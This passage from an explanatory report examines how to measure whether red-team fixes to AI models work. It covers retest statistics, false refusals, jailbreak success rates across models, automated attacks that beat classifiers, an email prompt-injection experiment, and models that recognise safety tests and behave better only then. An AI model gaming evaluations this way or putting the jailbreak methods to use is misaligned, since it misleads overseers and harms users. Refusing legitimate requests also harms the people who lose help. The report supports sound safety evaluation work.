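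The simplest way to separate the effects is to run the same attacker, with the same budget, against four test copies of the system: the old version, the old version with the new classifier, the old version with the new access limits, and the old version with both. This shows how much each change contributes against that attacker. It can't measure the effect of bans or charges, which work by changing what real people do.

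For those, the company could use a staged rollout with a comparison group. For two weeks, it might switch on the new classifier for only a random tenth of accounts, while applying every other measure to everyone. Suppose the success rate falls from 20% to 8% in the accounts with the classifier and from 20% to 15% in the comparison group. The 5-point fall in the comparison group must have other causes, so the classifier probably accounts for 7 of the 12 points.

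Testing a new classifier on some accounts and comparing them with the rest works badly if attackers can move between the two groups. Someone who controls hundreds of accounts will soon notice which ones still work and send everything through them. The comparison group then receives the attacker's best attempts, and the new classifier looks more effective than it is. Assigning whole organisations instead of single accounts reduces the problem, but only if the company can tell which accounts belong together.

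For some harms, a company shouldn't leave a comparison group unprotected. Few people would accept delaying a filter against biological weapons by two weeks to get a cleaner experiment. The company could instead have the new filter label the comparison group's conversations without blocking them, while the old filter keeps blocking and staff act at once on anything severe. For everyday fraud, a short delay for some accounts seems much easier to defend.

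### The verdict on the invented fix

The invented company now runs its adaptive retest. New testers attack 300 new goals, which the company selected in the same way as the first 300, with one attempt at each. The judge flags 24 responses, compared with 42 before the fix. If the judge's error rates are unchanged, the corrected rate is

(0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5%. The old rate was 10.6%, so it has fallen by 7.1 percentage points. The 95% interval for the fall is about 1 to 13 points, ignoring uncertainty about the judge. The replay suggested that the fix stopped 95% of attacks, while the adaptive retest suggests a reduction of about two thirds.

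Even that result depends on the judge's error rates, which the fix may have changed. If the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 3%, the corrected rate becomes 5.7%, and if it rises to 7%, the corrected rate becomes 1.2%. If the company labels a new sample as large as the first and finds the same error rates, the estimate stays at 7.1 points, but the interval widens to about −1 to 15. The fix probably still worked, but the company could no longer rule out that it made no difference unless it labelled many more harmless responses.

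The assistant has also become less helpful. It declined 2% of legitimate requests about scams before the fix (10 of 500) and 5% afterwards (25 of 500). With separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 0.7 to 5.3 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The company's release rule set two limits in advance. The assistant may decline at most 6 of 300 legitimate requests, or 2%, and it now declines 5%. Testers may reach at most 15 of 300 goals with up to ten attempts at each, but the retest allowed only one attempt. A one-attempt success rate of 3.5% could mean that testers would reach about 11 goals in ten attempts, if the same few attacks always work and the rest never do, or about 91, if every goal is equally easy to reach. The fix fails the limit on declined requests, and the company doesn't yet know whether it meets the limit on goals reached.

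Whether preventing some scams justifies refusing more legitimate questions depends on how many people ask for each kind of help. Suppose that out of every million messages, 100 ask for help with fraud and 2,000 are legitimate questions about scams. The fix then prevents about 7 harmful answers and causes about 60 more refusals. If a typical scam letter costs a victim thousands of pounds, annoying 60 users may be acceptable. The fix is much harder to justify if many of the 60 are pensioners who wanted to know whether a message was genuine and then paid the scammer.

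Developers sometimes deliberately block requests that are probably harmless, to be surer of catching the dangerous ones. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and it made its classifiers' margin for cybersecurity wider on Claude Fable 5 than on earlier models. A company can reasonably make the same choice about fraud, but it should openly change its limit and explain why before it sees the next result.

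It is better here to delay the release and read the 25 refusals. If most of them mention parcels, the assistant has probably learned to avoid the subject, and the engineers can add harmless parcel questions to its training. The next retest will then need new goals and new legitimate requests, because the engineers have seen the current ones.

The company could later check the result on real users through a staged rollout. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 10.6% to 3.5%, it would need about 200 fraud attempts in each group. At 100 attempts per million messages, each group would need about two million messages, even if the monitor finds every attempt.

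### Whether the protection lasts

A fix can stop working even if nobody changes it, because attackers improve. UK AISI reports that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers had withstood more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming, with only one fully successful attack. AISI then developed an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against them, and believes it was the first automated attack to do so. The only information the method needed from the system was whether it had blocked each input. The 3,700 hours were good evidence of how well the classifiers resisted manual attacks, but poor evidence of how well they would resist automated attacks that had not yet been developed.

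According to 智东西, two outside teams in more recent tests used over 225 hours and 42,000 requests to attack the cybersecurity safeguards of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 without finding a universal jailbreak. This suggests that manual attacks now take a lot of effort, but no one knows how long that will last.

Protection can also weaken when a developer releases a new model. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the red-team study in which fixed disguises almost always failed, compared three Anthropic models on the same harmful requests. Franco works at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, not Anthropic. A response counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models classified it as harmful.

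| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, which adapts to the target's answers | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| A single persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both attacks together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

Fable 5 was clearly harder to attack than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was easier to attack than either. The largest change was in persuasion attacks, which succeeded about 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5.

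Part of this difference may be due to a stronger attacker, which might well write more persuasive requests. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the others and used a newer attacking model, because the first was no longer the strongest available. The model that scored attempts during the tree search also changed, although the final judges stayed the same. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would show how much of the difference the change of attacker explains.

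Fable 5 also did better than Opus 4.8 partly because it answered less often. During the tree search, Opus 4.8 responded to 91% of attempts, Fable 5 to 56% and Fable 5.1 to 76%. Among the requests each model answered, the search succeeded at similar rates of 10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1%, respectively. If Anthropic had made Fable 5.1 less cautious to reduce false refusals, that would explain some of the lost protection, but a comparison that uses only harmful requests can't show whether this happened. The persuasion results are harder to explain this way, because persuasion succeeded on 0.7% of the requests Fable 5 answered and 9.5% of those Fable 5.1 answered.

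The three models also failed on different kinds of requests. Opus 4.8 was weaker on technical requests such as exploit development, where both Fable models almost never failed. On Fable 5.1, persuasion worked for 45.6% of psychological manipulation requests. A team that tested Fable 5.1 only by replaying the attacks that had succeeded on Opus 4.8 would probably have missed most of Fable 5.1's weaknesses.

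Some of this variation may be close to random. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 small models trained on 25 collections of text. For each collection, they took three models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order in which it reads the text. They made two versions of each model by running the same safety training with the examples in a different order. They then drew 20 responses from each version to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and measured how often it failed to refuse.

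Two copies of one original model, trained on the safety examples in different orders, failed on almost the same prompts. The correlation between their refusal patterns was 0.984 after correcting for chance variation in the responses. It was 0.811 for models trained on the same text from different seeds, and 0.779 when the text also differed. Which jailbreaks worked therefore depended far more on the particular training run than on the text. The text had more influence on how often jailbreaks worked overall, accounting for about half the variation between models.

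Chang and colleagues also compared 91 standard ways of wording a jailbreak. The one that worked best on a model was also the best on its close copy in 67% of pairs, but in only 27% of pairs when the second model came from a different seed. The 27% figure understates how useful old attacks remain, because two nearly equal methods can easily swap ranks. The top 10% of prompts on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from a different seed.

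These models had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial systems, and the study counted any failure to refuse as a success for the attacker. If the pattern holds for larger models, a company that retrains an existing model can rely fairly heavily on its old attacks, though a real fix changes the content of the training and not just its order. A company that builds a new model from scratch should search for attacks again, even if it uses the same text and safety training. The old attacks would expose many of the new model's weaknesses but could easily miss its worst one.

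The company should therefore repeat the adaptive retest after each new base model and each major change to the filters. It should also do so when a much better attacker becomes available, even if the assistant hasn't changed. Between retests, it can rely on a replay for every small update.

### When the model recognises a test

A model may behave better during a test because it detects the test. OpenAI reported in late 2026 that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to *AI safety*, a page of AI news on AIAIAI.FYI. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated.

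This can create an improvement where there is none. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise fails at a rate *u*. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, then

measured failure rate = (1 − *r*) × *u*.

With *u* at 20% and *r* at 10%, the measured rate is 18%. If a new version recognises 60% of the tests and *u* stays the same, the measured rate falls to 8%. The developer would report that failures had more than halved, although the failure rate for real users would not have changed.

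A model can come to recognise that it is being tested. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public experiment in which people emailed an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 to try to trick it into revealing a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. But after about 500 emails, the assistant wrote in its memory that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise rather than organic malicious activity". It also read emails in batches at first, and an obvious attack at the start of a batch made it more suspicious of the emails that followed. Irarrázaval then changed the setup so that the assistant read each email separately.

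The experiment is encouraging, since many of the attacks were varied and some were sophisticated. But the 6,000 failures are weaker evidence than they would be if the assistant hadn't been expecting attacks. An ordinary assistant might receive one malicious email among a hundred harmless ones and have no reason to expect it. The assistant was also told not to reply, so most attackers learned nothing from their failures.

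Recognizing a test distorts the results less when the clue is part of the attack. If a model refuses because a request has the strange wording of a known jailbreak, it will also refuse a real attacker who uses that wording. The results are misleading when the clue exists only in the test, such as a fictional company with an implausible name, a mailbox containing only attacks, or a task with no ordinary work around it. Agents that can explore their surroundings have more chances to notice these clues than a chat assistant that sees only one message.

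A company can remove many of these clues by starting each attack in a new session, mixing attacks with ordinary requests, and basing its scenarios on real conversations, with the users' consent. To test for recognition directly, the invented company could copy 200 of its scenarios and add an obvious sign of a test to each copy, such as a victim called "Test Customer". If the old assistant refuses both versions equally often, but the fixed one refuses the marked versions much more often, the fix has probably taught the assistant to respond to signs of testing, and the company should expect a smaller improvement in live traffic than in its retest.

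## Reporting an exercise so that outsiders can judge it

The invented fraud company could announce that its fix had reduced successful attacks by two thirds. That would be a fair summary of its retest, but a bank that wanted to offer the assistant to its customers would not learn who attacked, how many attempts they had, or that the assistant now refuses more legitimate questions. The bank needs a report with at least these items.

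| Item | Why readers need it | Entry for the invented exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Target version and settings | The same model without its filters is a different target | The version planned for release, all filters on, no account bans |
| Threat model | The result applies only to similar attackers | An adult with an ordinary account and no technical skill |
| Instructions | Their wording can change the success rate | The full text, and any changes between rounds |
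| Testers and pay | Skill and incentives affect what people find | Each tester's background, hours and pay |
| Attack budget | More attempts produce more successes | One attempt at each of 300 goals, up to six messages long |
| Judge and its error rates | Judges can disagree about which system is safer | Catches 90% of harmful responses, wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones |
| Results per category | An average can hide a serious weakness | Separate counts for phishing, fake investments and impersonation |
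| Fixes made | A narrow fix may stop only the known attacks | Filter extended to parcel messages; retraining on false bank trainers |
| Retest results | A fix may not work | 3.5% of new goals reached, down from 10.6% |
| False refusals | Refusing everything would stop every attack | 5% of legitimate requests, up from 2% |
| Anything withheld or untested | Silence can look like a clean result | Wording of successful attacks withheld; romance scams untested |

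The attack budget entry shows that the retest allowed fewer attempts than the company's release rule specifies, which readers would not learn from the announcement.

Writing all this down takes a fairly small share of the total effort. Ofcom estimated that a fictional company's first exercise, on content about eating disorders, would take 143 person-days, including 15 to draft the report.

### Reading what OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra

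OpenAI's documents on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, show how a reader can use the list. OpenAI reports the target's settings for at least some tests. It ran Astra without production safeguards on two benchmarks that require a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 78.5% and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores measure the model's ability, so evidence about the safeguards has to come from other tests. A reader who missed the note about safeguards might think that anyone with an account could get a working attack four times in ten.

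One such test is OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests. A reader needs to know the attack budget to interpret that figure. If each request was attempted only once, an attacker who made five independent attempts at each could succeed at least once on as many as 36% of the requests.

The retest results are only partly present, because OpenAI's safety overview gives no success rate for the new automated attacks.

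Astra's system card, the document in which OpenAI reports the model's safety tests, also has a log of changes. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. It also noted updates to some of its alignment evaluations, so anyone who compares Astra with another model should check that both were tested on the same version. Every report should have such a log so that a reader who finds two different figures for the same test can tell which is right.

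### The charge of "security theater"

For *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six exercises on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming is, how to do it or what to report. They argue that companies come close to "security theater" when they present such a loosely defined activity as the answer to every risk.

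Specific examples of harmful behaviour were published for only three of the six exercises, and the full set of attacks for only one. None had a published total cost. Every exercise found problems, yet none led the developer to cancel a release. The developers may have fixed the problems first, but they often gave few details of their fixes, and there was no standard way to report an improvement, so outsiders often couldn't tell whether the fixes were sufficient.

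Feffer and colleagues want every report to state the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what the developer did about the findings, and what other evaluations the system has had. The last is a sensible addition to the list above, because another evaluation may reveal problems the red team missed.

The main reply to this criticism is that discovery is useful without measurement. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that in all six cases red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual abuse, similarly says in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) that expert testers can find new kinds of attack, though their results generally aren't meant to be statistically representative. When government testers found the weakness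 that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, the finding was valuable even without a success rate.

This reply is convincing to engineers but much less helpful to a customer or regulator, who can't tell from a list of repaired failures whether the system is safe enough. A company that has only searched for failures should say so clearly and make no claim about how rare they are.

The criticism is also based on exercises from 2023 and earlier, and on what companies chose to disclose about them. Some reporting has since improved. For example, Anthropic's studies of its classifiers give the hours spent attacking, the number of messages and the share of real traffic refused. But its account of the government testing gives neither hours nor success rates, so the criticism still applies to some recent publications.

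### When more failures mean better testing

Tech Coalition points out that a rise in harmful outputs can come from better testing, such as wider coverage, new attack scenarios or better detection. A count also means little without the number of attempts, since 500 harmful outputs are 50% of 1,000 attempts but 0.005% of 10 million. If readers punish companies for high counts, companies have a reason to test less or publish less.

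This is right, but a company could use the same argument to excuse any bad result, and the Tech Coalition represents companies that would benefit if readers stopped counting failures. Its paper suggests preventing this by reporting any important change in methods, coverage or detection alongside the results, so that readers can compare the parts that stayed the same.

Suppose the invented company repeats its exercise a year later with 300 new English goals, chosen the same way, and 300 Polish ones. People confirm 70 harmful responses, up from 29. If 12 are in English and 58 in Polish, the assistant has probably improved in English, and the company has found a weakness in Polish that may have existed all along. If 60 are in English, the assistant has almost certainly become less safe. The total is the same in both cases, so the company has to publish the two counts separately.

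In Britain it is a crime to make or possess child sexual abuse material, even for a test, so testers have to use lawful substitutes. The report should explain which ones they used, so that readers don't assume the model passed tests that nobody ran. If a test produces illegal material by accident, the company must report it to the authorities. The Tech Coalition wants companies to keep these cases separate from material that users encountered. Otherwise, a company that tests thoroughly could appear to have more abuse on its service than one that doesn't test at all.

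### What guidance asks for after a fix

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, which the nonprofit security organisation published in October 2026, divides an exercise into eight phases, ending with reporting and then remediation. The manual emphasises reproducible findings and measurable outcomes, and a retest needs both, but retesting is not a phase of its own. A team that followed the phases strictly in order would finish its report before fixing anything, and would then need to add a second part with the retest results.

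Ofcom is more explicit about repeating the work. Its ten good practices include a new assessment after every major change, ideally both before and after the developer adds safety measures. It also suggests that evaluators set a threshold in advance for what counts as unsafe, publish their methods so that others can reproduce the results, and be prepared to cancel the release. A company that did all this would have most of the evidence it needs to judge whether a fix worked. However, the practices don't require the same attack budget in both rounds, and they are suggestions in a discussion paper with no legal force.

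Ofcom also gives a reason to insist on a retest. In 2023, the company NewsGuard tested whether ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard would produce false narratives, five months after their developers had reportedly strengthened the safeguards. Both still did, to the same degree as before. Ofcom asked readers for more examples of red-team results that had led to new safeguards "which were then proven to make a model safer".

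### What outside assessors may see and publish

A company that reports on its own exercise chooses what to leave out, so an outsider who has seen the full evidence can make the report more credible. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. METR publishes the results, and Anthropic can't veto them, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). But *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

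Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, but a red-team report could face the same problem. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the removal, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but they know which conclusions depend on it.

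OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of one pilot. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff may examine a handful of models, including their raw reasoning, as well as selected internal evaluations and many transcripts from earlier runs. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

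Transluce controls the content of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report first and can request the removal of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction could matter a great deal, since a company's most capable model may be unreleased. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. Transluce will also tell the public which access requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

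Critics consider the access too narrow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but researchers told NPR that the pilots fall far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

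Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert oversight, in training, evaluations and internal use. Within weeks, in early December, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had reduced the study to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. It is hard to tell from the public statements who is right. But Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, so readers know about the dispute before any results appear. A company that hires outside red-teamers should give them the same right.

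Payment can also weaken independence, because an assessor that depends on a developer's fees may hesitate to publish a harsh report. Transluce accepts no fee from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture, whose work will include red-teaming models and testing safeguards, although Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). No standards exist yet for what such assessors should see or how they should report it, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges, so for now each report has to state its own terms.

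### Public safety indexes

A public index applies the same tests to many models, so a developer can't choose only the tests that favor its own model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index made up of four public evaluations and a new test of common attack techniques. The score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to refusals.

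A combined score can hide large differences between models. Suppose the score is a weighted average in which the refusal rate on harmful requests counts twice as much as the answer rate on harmless ones. A model that refused 97% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score 88, and so would a model that managed 88% on both. The first would refuse 30% of harmless requests and the second 12%, so a company choosing between them needs both rates as well as the score.

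The index deliberately starts with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models, which anyone can download, without safety classifiers. This is reasonable because an attacker can run such a model without classifiers. But the index can't show how safe a product is if a company builds it on an open-weight model and adds its own filters.

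An outside index can help check a developer's claims. If a company reports a large improvement on its own tests but its index score hardly changes, the difference needs explaining. It may be harmless, since the index may not cover the weakness the company fixed. A rise in the index score is also weak evidence if the developer could train on the questions. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private for this reason, and uses public contests to collect new attacks. An index still can't replace an adaptive retest of one company's latest fix.

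### Publishing enough without helping attackers

Most items on the reporting list, such as costs, hours, numbers of attempts and the judge's error rates, would give an attacker little help in getting past a filter. Feffer and colleagues consider cost figures relatively safe to release. They also think reports should name any significant risks that the team knowingly left untested. Naming these risks might attract some attackers to them, but customers would otherwise assume that somebody had tested for them.

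The wording of a successful attack and a precise account of what a classifier misses are much more dangerous to publish. A company can instead publish the general type of attack, its severity, the number of goals it reached and whether the fix stopped it. It can give the full details to an outside assessor, who confirms that the public summary is accurate.

Researchers can often publish a flaw in ordinary software once the developer has fixed it. Doing so is riskier with language models because a jailbreak fixed in one model may still work on other companies' models. Developers also cannot recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model, and Ofcom cites research showing that users can remove such a model's safety filters fairly easily.

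Secrecy also has a drawback, because developers may do little about weaknesses that the public can't see. Feffer and colleagues found that most published weaknesses persisted, including some that researchers had reported directly to developers. One exception was an attack that made ChatGPT reveal its training data. OpenAI changed ChatGPT only after the researchers published their paper, 90 days after first notifying the company. The timing suggests that publication helped, though a single case can't prove that it caused the change.

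Testers and developers should therefore agree on a deadline before the exercise starts. The invented company might let its testers describe any fraud weakness in general terms after 90 days, whether or not it has fixed the problem, because scam letters are already easy to find. Even a general description may reveal too much about a jailbreak that gives real help with biological weapons, so the testers should instead report an overdue fix to an outside assessor or the government.
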